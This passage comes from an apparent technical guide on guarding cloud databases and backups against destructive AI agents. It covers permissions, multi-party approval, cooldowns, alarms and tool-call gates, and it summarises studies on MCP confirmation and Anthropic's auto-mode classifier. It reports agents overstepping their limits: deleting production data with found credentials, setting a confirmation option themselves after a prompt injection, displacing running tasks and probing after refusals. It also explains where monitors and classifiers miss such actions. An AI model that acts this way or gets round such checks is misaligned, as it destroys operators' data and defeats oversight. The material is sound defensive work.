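If the agent has no database password and can't change its own permissions, it can destroy the database alone only when it can both modify and delete it. An agent that can only modify could still turn off protection on `bookings`, which would let a script with deletion rights delete it. An agent that can only delete suits cleanup work, because it can remove only databases whose protection somebody else has turned off.

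That cleanup agent also needs permission to create snapshots, which AWS lists as a separate permission for deletions. Without that permission, the agent can presumably delete a database only by skipping the final snapshot.

The hotel can also deny the agent all changes to databases tagged "production". The agent then can't resize them either, so a person or another program has to do that. The agent also must not have the separate permission to change tags, or it could lift the restriction by removing the tag.

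### Services with a separate permission

Other services let customers deny permission to remove a guard while still allowing ordinary changes. One example in the table is EC2 images, the templates from which customers start virtual machines. AWS's *DisableImageDeregistrationProtection* describes an operation that only turns off an image's protection.

| Guard | Permission that lifts it | Does ordinary editing include it? |
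|---|---|---|
| RDS deletion protection | Modify the database | Yes |
| Azure resource lock | Manage locks | No |
| S3 governance mode | Bypass the lock | No |
| EC2 image protection | Turn off the image's protection | No |

A separate permission for removing a guard helps only if the company gives it to someone other than whoever can delete the resource. Azure's Owner role includes both deletion and lock management, so an agent with that role can remove a lock and then delete the resource it protected.

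Some credentials limit where the holder can act but not what they can do there. Abdelwahab describes Railway tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and customers can narrow a project token to a single environment. A staging-only token would probably have kept the PocketOS agent away from the production volume. But a production token limited to `bookings` could still let its holder delete `bookings`.

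### Second-person approval in Azure Backup

Sometimes one administrator needs both powers, but only occasionally. Azure Backup handles this with a separate resource called a Resource Guard, which a second person owns. Besides the two changes that always need this check, such as turning off soft delete, Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* lists critical changes that customers can exempt:

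- stopping backups, whether or not the existing data stay
- shortening the retention period or making backups less frequent
- turning off a vault's immutability, if nobody has locked it permanently
- obtaining the security PIN for Azure's backup software.

Suppose the hotel's backup administrator wants to cut retention from 30 days to seven. The process has two stages of preparation and four steps for the change itself:

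1. The security administrator creates the Resource Guard and gives the backup administrator permission only to read it.
2. The backup administrator links the backup vault to it.
3. When the change comes up, the backup administrator asks for access.
4. The security administrator grants a temporary role, "Backup MUA Operator".
5. The backup administrator makes the change. Azure checks for permission on both the vault and the Resource Guard.
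6. The security administrator withdraws the role, or it expires.

The approval lasts as long as the role does. Microsoft advises customers always to set a start and an end date.

The role covers a type of work rather than a single request. If the security administrator grants it for an hour so that a colleague can shorten one retention period, the colleague, or an agent using the colleague's credentials, could also turn off soft delete during that hour. Keeping the assignment short and using a separate Resource Guard for each important vault both reduce this risk. Granting the broader Contributor role by mistake would be worse, because it includes the right to delete the Resource Guard.

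The check covers only backups in the vault. Somebody with rights over the original database can still delete it without asking anyone.

### Second-person approval in AWS Backup

AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists the operations that multi-party approval protects in AWS Backup: granting or revoking access to restore from a vault, and attaching or detaching the team that approves such requests. The list doesn't include deleting a backup or turning off the RDS flag.

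The feature is for a company that has lost control of its main account. Its backups sit in a "logically air-gapped" vault, a type with extra security features, and the company needs a way to reach them from elsewhere. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends a second AWS organisation for recovery, which also manages the approval team. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* describes what happens to a request:

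1. Somebody in the recovery account requests access to the vault. AWS checks that person's ordinary permissions first, and rejects the request if they are missing.
2. The request waits, and the approvers get an email with a link to it.
3. The approvers see who made the request, from which account, and any comments. Each one approves or rejects it.
4. When enough people have approved, AWS runs the request automatically, provided that the requester still has permission.

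The company chooses how many approvals it needs, such as three from a team of five. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* sets a 24-hour limit for responses, after which silence counts as rejection. Once the team is active, changing its members or threshold, or detaching it from a vault, requires the team's own approval, so one administrator can't remove the check.

Approval can also delay a recovery. If the hotel has to restore `bookings` within eight hours and three approvers are asleep, waiting for them uses up part of that time. In March 2026 AWS added test requests that show whether approvers are active and reachable. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes these tests as a remedy for teams that stop responding as people leave or lose interest.

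### Approval for one exact statement

Snowflake ties each approval more closely to the change. Its multi-party approval feature became generally available on 4 August 2026, according to *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (Snowflake, 2026). The feature covers changes to retention for Time Travel, which lets customers recover earlier versions of their data. The list of protected operations doesn't include dropping a table, so the approval applies to changes in the recovery window but not to the deletion.

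Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* explains that a protected statement fails with an error and a request number. The user then gives a reason, and the approvers vote. A single rejection ends the request. If the request is approved, the user must run exactly the same statement within three days. Approval to cut retention on one table from 30 days to seven therefore doesn't permit a cut to zero, or a cut on another table.

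| | Azure Resource Guard | AWS Backup | Snowflake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval covers | Any protected change, while the role lasts | One request | One exact statement |
| Who approves | The person who controls the Resource Guard | A set number of people from a team | By default, two people from a list |
| Time to collect approvals | The company decides | 24 hours | 1 to 14 days, with a default of 3 |
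| When the change can run | Until the role ends | At once, automatically | Within 3 days of approval |

The facts can change during Snowflake's three days. The hotel could approve a shorter retention period on Monday because a good backup exists, lose that backup on Tuesday and run the statement on Wednesday. AWS avoids most of that delay by running the request as soon as the last approval arrives, but the requester then has no chance to reconsider.

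### If somebody takes over an approver's account

If one administrator can reset the passwords of all five approvers, that administrator could alone satisfy a rule that needs three approvals out of five. An attacker could then take over the administrator's account instead of three approvers' accounts. Wu and colleagues' rule about common control would count those five approvers as one principal.

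In February 2026, AWS began requiring approvers to enter a six-digit code sent to their registered email address, within ten minutes and with at most three attempts. According to AWS (2026), this stops identity administrators from impersonating approvers by resetting their credentials. In May, AWS (2026) announced the same requirement for votes on air-gapped vaults. A single contractor who runs both the logins and the email may still be able to approve everything, because the codes are sent to mailboxes that the contractor controls.

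In Snowflake, nobody can delete an active approver's account, and resetting an approver's password or changing their email address needs approval. Accounts for automated services can't be approvers, which excludes an agent that runs under one. By default, approvers can vote for their own requests, but each request needs two approvals, so one other person still has to agree. If a company lowers the number to one and leaves self-approval on, an administrator on the approver list can approve their own change alone.

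In Azure, an attacker who takes over only the security administrator's account still needs rights over the vault, so the danger is an attacker who controls both accounts. Microsoft rates the separation as weakest when the vault and the Resource Guard share a subscription, and strongest when they are in different tenants, which are separate directories of users. Credentials stolen from the main tenant then aren't enough. Separate tenants are harder to set up and test, and a small hotel may not have anyone to run the second one.

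Emergency access is another way to remove a guard. If all the approvers are unavailable, Snowflake's support team can intervene after a formal support ticket. This can keep a company from locking itself out, but an attacker might try to persuade support staff to intervene.

### A delay that starts when protection goes off

A company can also slow down guard removal, which helps even when one principal can both remove the guard and perform the operation it blocks. AWS's *Protect an Amazon EC2 AMI from deregistration* describes an optional 24-hour cooldown for EC2 images. A deregistered image can't be used to start new machines. With the cooldown enabled, if somebody turns off the protection at 18:00 on Friday, nobody can deregister the image until 18:00 on Saturday, whatever their permissions.

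The cooldown raises t(s), the shortest time to an irrecoverable loss, from seconds to a day. Suppose the hotel's booking software exists only as one image, and someone turns off its protection on Friday evening. Staff who learn of the change immediately have a full day to turn protection back on. If they first hear of it on Monday morning, the cooldown will have ended 39 hours earlier.

Unlike soft-deleted data, an image in its cooldown period works normally, so nothing looks wrong until the wait is over. The hotel therefore needs an alarm as well as the delay.

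Protection is off by default for every image, and customers choose whether to add the cooldown when they turn protection on. Without the cooldown, protection is an ordinary flag that customers can remove without delay. The cooldown causes little trouble for planned work, since staff can turn off protection the day before they retire an image.

The process AWS describes for deleting an RDS database has no equivalent wait. A company could imitate one by letting only a scheduled program turn off the deletion protection flag, a day after somebody asks for it.

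### Protection that turns itself back on

A program can restore a guard that was left off by accident. AWS Config, a service that checks resources against rules, has a rule called *rds-instance-deletion-protection-enabled*. It runs when an RDS database's configuration changes and marks the database as non-compliant if deletion protection is off. The rule only reports the problem, so the company has to add a repair step that turns protection back on.

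Automatic repair works well when a long time passes between someone turning protection off and the deletion. In the earlier example of the cancelled move, a repair within an hour would have prevented the loss three months later. It wouldn't help against an agent that deletes the database ten seconds after turning protection off.

The repair program can also interfere with legitimate work. If staff turn off protection to retire a database and then spend half an hour checking the archive, the program may turn protection back on before they finish. They could switch off the repair program, but then it would no longer restore protection on other databases where someone had forgotten to turn it back on.

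A better solution is a removal permit that names one resource and has an expiry time. For example, the manager approves removal for `bookings-old` from 14:00 to 15:00. The repair program ignores that database during that hour. If the database still exists at 15:00, the program turns protection back on.

When temporary permission to weaken a guard expires, the system also has to restore the guard. After Azure's temporary role expires, the administrator can't make further critical changes, but a retention period they shortened while they had the role stays short.

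The repair program needs strong permissions. On RDS, the same permission turns protection on and off, so an agent that obtains the program's credentials can remove the flag from every database it manages. EC2 images allow a safer design because they have separate permissions for turning protection on and off, and a repair program needs only the first. Turbot's *Control*, a commercial product that sets image protection according to a company's policy, uses both permissions.

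### An alarm for the RDS flag

Elastic's detection rule, mentioned earlier, searches AWS's log of API requests. An entry matches if all of these are true:

- the request modified an RDS database or cluster
- it succeeded
- its details explicitly set deletion protection to false.

The rule doesn't match a database created without protection, or a refused attempt to turn protection off. Refused attempts by an agent are also worth knowing about, so a company might add a second alarm for them.

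Elastic rates the alert as medium severity, with a risk score of 47. If a company wakes its staff only for high-severity alerts, they would not see this one until morning if it fired overnight. The company could raise the severity for a few named production databases and keep it at medium for the rest, since retiring a database triggers the same alert.

Elastic tells analysts to find out who made the change, whether that principal normally manages databases, and whether a migration or maintenance explains it. They should also look for related events before and after the change:

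- deletion of the database or cluster
- changes to network access rules
- changes to the database's configuration or backup retention
- sudden removal of backups or snapshots.

If deletion protection is turned off at 14:00 and backup retention drops to zero at 14:01, routine maintenance is a less likely explanation than if only deletion protection had been turned off.

### Could the alarm stop a nine-second deletion?

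The nine-second PocketOS deletion involved no flag, so this alarm would not have fired. Suppose instead that an agent turns off protection on `bookings` and the deletion takes effect nine seconds later.

Elastic's rule runs every five minutes, or 300 seconds. If someone removes the guard at a random moment and the deletion follows 9 seconds later, the chance that the rule runs in between is 9 ÷ 300, or 3%. For any gap of g seconds up to 300, the chance is g ÷ 300.

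| Time from removal to deletion | Chance of a check in between | Average time left after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 3% | 4.5 seconds |
| 1 minute | 20% | 30 seconds |
| 4 minutes | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 24 hours | 100% | Nearly 24 hours |

These figures are too optimistic because log entries don't arrive instantly. Even in the 3% of cases where a check runs before the deletion, someone would have only a few seconds to read the alert and turn protection back on, so in practice the alarm could not stop this deletion. Checking every ten seconds would raise the chance of a check to 90% but still leave no time for a person to respond.

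A team can be sure of stopping a deletion only if the gap is longer than the five-minute interval, the log delay and the response time combined. If the log takes five minutes and a person takes 20 to respond, the total is 30 minutes. A 24-hour cooldown leaves ample time if somebody is on duty.

Log delays can also cause a missed alert. Each check searches the last six minutes, overlapping the previous check by one minute. If the search filters by request time, an entry that arrives five minutes late has only a 20% chance of being found by any check. Searching by arrival time avoids this, so a company should confirm which time its system uses.

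Even if an alarm comes too late to save the database, an analyst can still use it to protect the backups. If the agent's next step is to delete old snapshots, blocking its credentials ten minutes later may preserve the copies the hotel needs.

### Testing the agent's credentials

Permissions are easy to misread because several policies can apply to one principal. The hotel can check their combined effect on a disposable database. An administrator creates `guard-test` with invented data and the same tags and access rules as `bookings`, turns on deletion protection, and takes one snapshot. A tester then sends the requests below with the agent's credentials, from the machine where the agent runs.

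| Request | Safe result | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off protection | Permission error | The setting changes |
| Delete the database | Permission error | An error that mentions deletion protection |
| Delete it again, after an administrator has turned protection off | Permission error | The deletion starts |
| Remove the "production" tag | Permission error | The tag disappears |
| Delete the snapshot | Permission error | The snapshot disappears |

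People are likely to leave out the third request. While protection is on, a refused deletion may show only that the flag works. The agent could still have permission to delete, and nobody would find out until the flag was off.

The administrator's change before the third request should trigger an alert, so the hotel can time how long the alert takes to reach someone. If the hotel uses automatic repair, it needs a short-lived permit to remove protection from `guard-test`. Otherwise, the repair program may turn protection back on before the tester sends the request.

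For EC2 images, a tester can check some permissions without changing anything. AWS's *EnableImageDeregistrationProtection* describes a "dry run" option that returns one error if the caller has permission and another if not. The dry run doesn't test the guard itself, so it doesn't show whether the image has a cooldown.

A pass applies only to the credentials the tester used. An agent may find others, as the PocketOS agent did, so the hotel should repeat the test with every credential on the agent's machine, and again whenever the agent's permissions change. An administrator can then delete `guard-test`.

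## Checks between an agent and its tools

Permissions set in advance what a credential can do. Because a gate checks each request separately, it can test conditions that permissions can't encode, such as whether a verified backup of the database exists.

### The gate as an algorithm

The gate receives each of the agent's requests before the tool runs it, and works in four steps:

1. Identify the exact target. A description isn't enough, since Grigorev believed that `terraform destroy` would remove only the duplicates. The gate needs the permanent identifier of every resource that the request would change.
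2. Read the recovery-relevant state from a source that the agent can't write to, such as the storage service's own list of backups.
3. Classify the effect: the request destroys data, weakens a guard or does neither.
4. Allow the request, refuse it or ask a person.

This rule covers both deletion and guard removal:

```
decide(request):
    target = the exact resource that the request would change
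    if target is unknown:
        return ASK
    if the owner forbids this change to target:
        return REFUSE
    if the owner lists target as disposable:
        return ALLOW

    before = recovery-relevant state, read with the gate's own credentials
    after  = the same state once the request has run
    if a fact needed below is missing:
        return ASK

    if the request deletes or overwrites data
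            and no verified backup would remain in after:
        return ASK
    if the request weakens a guard
            and after is outside the owner's limits:
        return ASK
    return ALLOW
```

At the hotel, the rule would give these results:

| Request | What the gate finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `bookings-test` | The owner lists it as disposable | Allow |
| Delete `bookings` | Its only backup would disappear with it | Ask |
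| Turn off protection on `bookings` | A script that doesn't use the gate could then delete it | Ask |
| Delete an export of `bookings` | The owner forbids agents to do this | Refuse |
| Run a cleanup script | The gate can't tell what the script would delete | Ask |

The list of disposable resources is itself a guard. If the agent can add `bookings` to it, the gate will allow the deletion without checking any backups. The list and the owner's limits must therefore be stored where the agent can't change them.

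Predicting the state after the request is often the hardest step. For a Terraform command the gate needs the plan, and for a script it may have to work out what each line does.

After a person approves a request, the gate should run the rule again just before forwarding the request, because a backup can disappear while the request waits. If the rule returns "ask" at night, the request may wait until morning.

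Some teams rely on written instructions instead of a gate. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a one-page rules file for coding agents and a gate in front of a simulated service. Behind the gate, agents sent forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked them all. With a neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of an error in the test script, every run with the rules file in this comparison also had the gate, so the test didn't measure whether the file alone makes agents more careful.

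### Who asks before a destructive call?

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server provides tools, such as one that deletes files. The host, the application or toolkit that runs the model, sends the model's calls to the server. The host can prompt the user to confirm a call before sending it. The server can also prompt the user, but only if the host relays the prompt.

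The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It doesn't require the host or the server to enforce this, or specify what a server should do when the host can't pass the server's request for confirmation to the user. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts and servers often leave confirmation to each other. One server for mapping software skips its own confirmation by default because its developers expect the host to ask.

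The researchers measured both sides by reading source code. The official MCP registry pointed to 29,242 GitHub repositories, of which 17,554 met the study's criteria. The researchers took the 200 with the most stars and 800 others at random. A program found 16,711 tools in this sample and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. Two AI models labelled 366 of those, a third settled disagreements, and 269 counted as destructive.

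A full listing of 40 repositories showed that the program had missed many destructive tools, so the researchers corrected their estimate. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%. Another 8.9% have only a check that the model can satisfy itself, for example by setting an option called `confirm` to true. Under 1% prompt a person for confirmation.

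A confirmation option that the model can set gives little protection. In one test, the user asked an agent to delete an old note, and text planted in a tool's output told the agent to delete a second one. When the server required the confirmation option and the planted text didn't mention it, the models tried to delete the second note 169 times. They succeeded 127 times by setting the option themselves.

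Of 41 popular open-source hosts, 32 have no approval step by default. Those 32 are 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 toolkits for building agents.

Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 tools with each of the 25 applications and weighted the pairs to represent the registry. In 60.7% of pairs, a destructive call would run with no enforced approval. This is mostly because 16 of the 25 applications (64%) enforce no approval by default, and servers prompt a person or refuse the call in only about 3% of pairs.

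The table shows what three changes would do, according to the study.

| Default behaviour | Destructive pairs with no enforced approval | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Harmless pairs in which the user gets a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every application asks unless the server labels the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
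| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Forwarding servers' confirmation requests achieves little because most servers never send one. Prompts from the host work much better because they don't need the server to do anything. Under the MCP specification, a tool without a label counts as destructive, so the host would prompt the user before running it. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that their servers label as read-only or non-destructive and run without requesting confirmation. If we include the tools that the program missed, the figure for all 41 hosts is at least 10.6%.

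Users would get these prompts in 82.6% of the pairs with a harmless tool that the program had flagged, up from 32.5%. The last change would make the tool refuse even when the application had already asked and the user had agreed, because most applications can't pass on a server's question.

The percentages count pairs of tools and applications, not calls or users, so an unpopular application counts as much as a popular one. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the 60.7% figure to 47.5%. The study's definition of "destructive" also includes sending messages and moving money. Two human reviewers checked 60 of the labels and found a few reversible or harmless actions that the AI models had labeled destructive.

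### Anthropic's auto mode

The MCP study checked for the presence of a prompt but didn't measure whether anyone reads it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People may therefore look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones.

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether an action may run. Anthropic describes the order of the checks:

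1. Fixed permission rules apply first.
2. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no further check.
3. For everything else, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier looks at it again and reasons step by step before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow a deletion, and prevents hostile text on a web page from influencing the decision. It also withholds useful evidence. If the agent lists the backups of `bookings` before deleting it, the classifier receives the command but not the list. Anthropic has since given the classifier the repository's current status before any Git command that could discard unsaved work.

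The default block rules cover some kinds of guard removal, such as turning off logging and changing the agent's own permissions. They also cover mass deletion of cloud storage.

A user can override many of these rules by asking for the exact action. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. *Ajar* (2026), an outside study, also found that the verdict depended on whether the user gave the instruction.

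A classifier that treats a user's agreement as authorisation can allow a destructive command when the user is mistaken. Grigorev agreed to the command that deleted his course platform. Such a classifier could have allowed it, because his messages gave no sign that the old state file described the production system.

Anthropic has published several measurements of the classifier.

| Test | Size | Result |
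|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | It missed 17% |
| Dangerous commands planted in a study with paid testers | 1,053 | It missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Not stated | It missed 12% at first and 7% after improvements |

In most of the misses Anthropic examined among the 52 real actions, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action.

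The study with paid testers compared the classifier with 1,053 people working on coding tasks in a test environment. For each tester, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

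Because people approved almost everything, they caught only six commands that the classifier missed, and the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let its agent run for longer. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they had no project of their own to lose. An engineer who gets one request a week to delete the company's main database would probably do better than 13.6%. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas `terraform destroy` looked reasonable to Grigorev.

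Anthropic acknowledges some of these limits and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In an earlier post, it concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully.

### Wrong state, substituted target, reused approval

A gate with a sensible policy can still let the wrong deletion through. Three research systems address different ways this can happen.

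| Failure | Example at the hotel | What the gate has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong state | An agent deletes `bookings-old` while the website still uses it | Current facts about the database |
| Substituted target | The manager approves deleting `bookings-test`, and the agent's request names `bookings` | Whether the request matches the approval exactly |
| Reused approval | The manager approves overwriting a file on Monday, and the agent does it again on Tuesday | Whether anyone has already used the approval |

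#### Rules about the current state

*LEANGUARD* addresses operations requested in the wrong state. Its rules use predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the request and the current state. In a simulated shop, one predicate is true only if the order belongs to the customer. The hotel could use the predicate "no application has connected to this database for 30 days".

The gate allows a call only if at least one rule permits that type of action, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no needed fact is missing. The last condition prevents the common mistake of assuming that nobody uses a database when a check found no connections only because the connection log was unavailable. *LEANGUARD* treats the missing log as an error and denies the request.

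The researchers tested five models from the Qwen family on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Without the gate, agents made at least 33 changes that the rules forbid. With the gate they made none, which follows from the design because the gate enforces those same rules. When refusals included an explanation, agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the gate, and the difference could be due to chance.

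A second test used hostile instructions and much stricter settings, under which agents could read data but mostly couldn't change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. However, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required changes. Agents still completed about 75% of the telephone company's tasks, which rarely required changes.

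#### Permission for one exact request

He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, tie each permission to a specific action on a specific version of a resource. Applied to the hotel, their design would work like this:

1. The agent proposes to delete `bookings-test`, version 12.
2. A separate service checks the proposal against the hotel's policy and signs a permission for that request only.
3. The agent sends the request and the permission to a gateway.
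4. The gateway compares the two. If the request now names `bookings`, the gateway refuses it.
5. The gateway marks the permission as used in a shared record.
6. The gateway sends the request with its own credential, and the database service deletes the resource only if it is still at version 12.

The permission also identifies one particular `bookings-test` database. If somebody deletes it and creates another with the same name, the old permission doesn't cover the new one.

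The shared record in step 5 also prevents permissions from being reused. In a test by He and Yu, each of 82 permissions worked exactly once despite a total of 6,560 attempts, many of them simultaneous. A permission still counts as used if the gateway never receives a reply, because the deletion may have gone through.

The tests ran on one computer, with a simulated target and scripted requests instead of an AI agent. In one test, a deliberately lenient policy approved a harmful change and the gateway carried it out, which shows that matching a request to its approval doesn't help if the approval was a mistake.

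#### Overrides that work once

*LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that damage resources already in use, for example by stopping a working program to take over its network port. Its gate records which task is using each resource and whether that task is still running properly. To displace a healthy task, an agent needs an override that names the requester, the task, the operation and the resource. The override expires after a set time and can be used only once.

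The test covered two small models and 60 invented conflicts. Even when instructed to preserve existing work, the agents displaced a healthy task without permission in 73.3% of cases. With the gate, they never did so, and the share of cases in which they safely completed their own task rose from 21.7% to 91.7%. A simple list of banned operations also prevented all the damage, but the agents safely completed their task in only 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, because the list also blocked useful operations.

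Stress tests found two weaknesses in the gate. The first version accepted a forged task name as proof of ownership, which the team corrected by also checking the requester's identity. The gate also still lets another agent displace a healthy task if that task fails to renew its record before the record expires.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

The rules in these three systems are fixed programs, whereas auto mode relies on a model's judgement. The two approaches have different problems.

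| Situation | Fixed rules | Model-based judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A command nobody anticipated | They block it, or miss it if they look only for certain wording | The model can often work out the effect, but may be wrong |
| A missing fact | They can refuse every time | The model may guess from names or from the user's words |
| False refusals | Few if the rules fit the work, many if they are too broad | Few in Anthropic's test, but harder to predict |

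Novel commands are the main difficulty for fixed rules. In its second test, *LEANGUARD* stopped 2,728 general shell commands because it couldn't determine what they would do. Coding agents do much of their work in a shell, so a gate like this would constantly interrupt them. Rules that match text can instead let through commands that should be stopped. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with `git push` misses a push written another way, and that a narrow rule allowing a command can let a destructive option through before the classifier checks it.

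A model handles unfamiliar wording better. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, auto mode's classifier is supposed to judge what the script does. But the model also has to identify which resources matter. Until a company configures auto mode, the classifier relies on clues such as "prod" in a server's name. The name `bookings` doesn't show that it is the hotel's only record of its reservations, so the hotel would have to list it in its configuration.

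False refusals are hard to compare because the studies measure them differently. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of calls. If errors were independent, an agent that made 200 such calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one false refusal. A false refusal does little harm if the agent can try a safer method, but it could stop an overnight job.

It makes sense to combine the two. The hotel could use fixed rules for `bookings` and its backups, where it knows the important facts in advance, and a classifier for everything else. The classifier should be able to block an action the fixed rules allow, but not allow one they forbid.

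Auto mode can work this way if the company puts each rule in the right place. An administrator's fixed deny rules apply before the classifier, and nobody can override them with a request. A developer can override the organisation's ordinary block rules in the classifier by adding an exception, so a rule against deleting `bookings` belongs among the fixed rules. Auto mode also ignores classifier settings stored in the project folder, because downloaded code could otherwise add its own exceptions.

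### What a refusal should tell the agent

The wording of a refusal can change what an agent does next. *LEANGUARD* compared a bare denial with one that named the broken rule and added a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm. The agents' next attempt was the same call 30% of the time after a bare denial and 22% of the time after an explained one. With the explanation, the share of refused actions that agents later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

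For a destructive operation, the message should state whether anything has changed, what the request would have done, and which fact or rule stopped it. It should then tell the agent to stop or to ask a particular person. The hotel could use messages like these:

| Situation | Message |
|---|---|
| The owner forbids the change | "Not run. Agents may not delete exports of `bookings`. Stop this part of the task and report it." |
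| A person has to decide | "Not run. Deleting `bookings` would leave no verified backup. Ask the manager and wait for an answer." |
| A fact is missing | "Not run. The backup list is unavailable, so the gate can't confirm that a copy exists. Ask the manager." |
| The result is unknown | "The deletion may have run. Do not send it again. Ask the manager to check." |

None of these messages includes the name of an option that skips the check. This matters because the test server's refusal in the MCP tests included the name of the confirmation option, and models often set it.

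A vague suggestion to find another way is also risky, because an agent that can't delete a database might empty its tables instead. Auto mode's refusal messages include an instruction to look for a safer method but not to work around the block. If a safe alternative exists, the gate can name it. Zhu and colleagues' gate offered alternatives in 81 cases, and agents completed the task safely in 73 of them.

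An agent can still ignore the message, so the gate needs a limit on repeated attempts. Auto mode stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and hands control to a person. If nobody is there, it ends the run. In Dhuri's test, the gate blocked 11 requests in the five steps where an agent tried to get past it. In one of those steps, after the first refusals, the agent listed the programs running on the machine. Repeated refusals are therefore worth an alert, even though the gate blocked each request.

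### Credentials used outside the gate

A gate in the agent's software does not restrict credentials used outside that software. Suppose the hotel's gate runs inside a coding agent, and a token that can delete `bookings` is in a file on the same computer. A script, a second agent or an intruder can use that token without going through the gate.

He and Yu make the same point about checks that run on the agent's side. They advise companies to list and restrict every other route to the resource, including direct API access, remote sessions, administrators' programs and tokens that one process inherits from another. Zhu and colleagues also say that their gate cannot cover commands sent directly from an administrator's shell.

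Stray credentials are easy to overlook. Dhuri built a closed environment to test boundaries but accidentally left API keys for four AI companies where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four keys, though no agent used a key for another company's service.

A safer design gives the agent no credential that can change the database. The gateway holds that credential, and the agent can only send requests to the gateway. Anyone who steals the agent's token still has to get past the gateway. In He and Yu's tests, the simulated target rejected three attempts to reach it directly.

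Even then, the hotel needs an administrator's credential for emergencies. The gate doesn't check what people do with that credential, so the hotel still depends on guards at the provider, such as a locked backup in another account.
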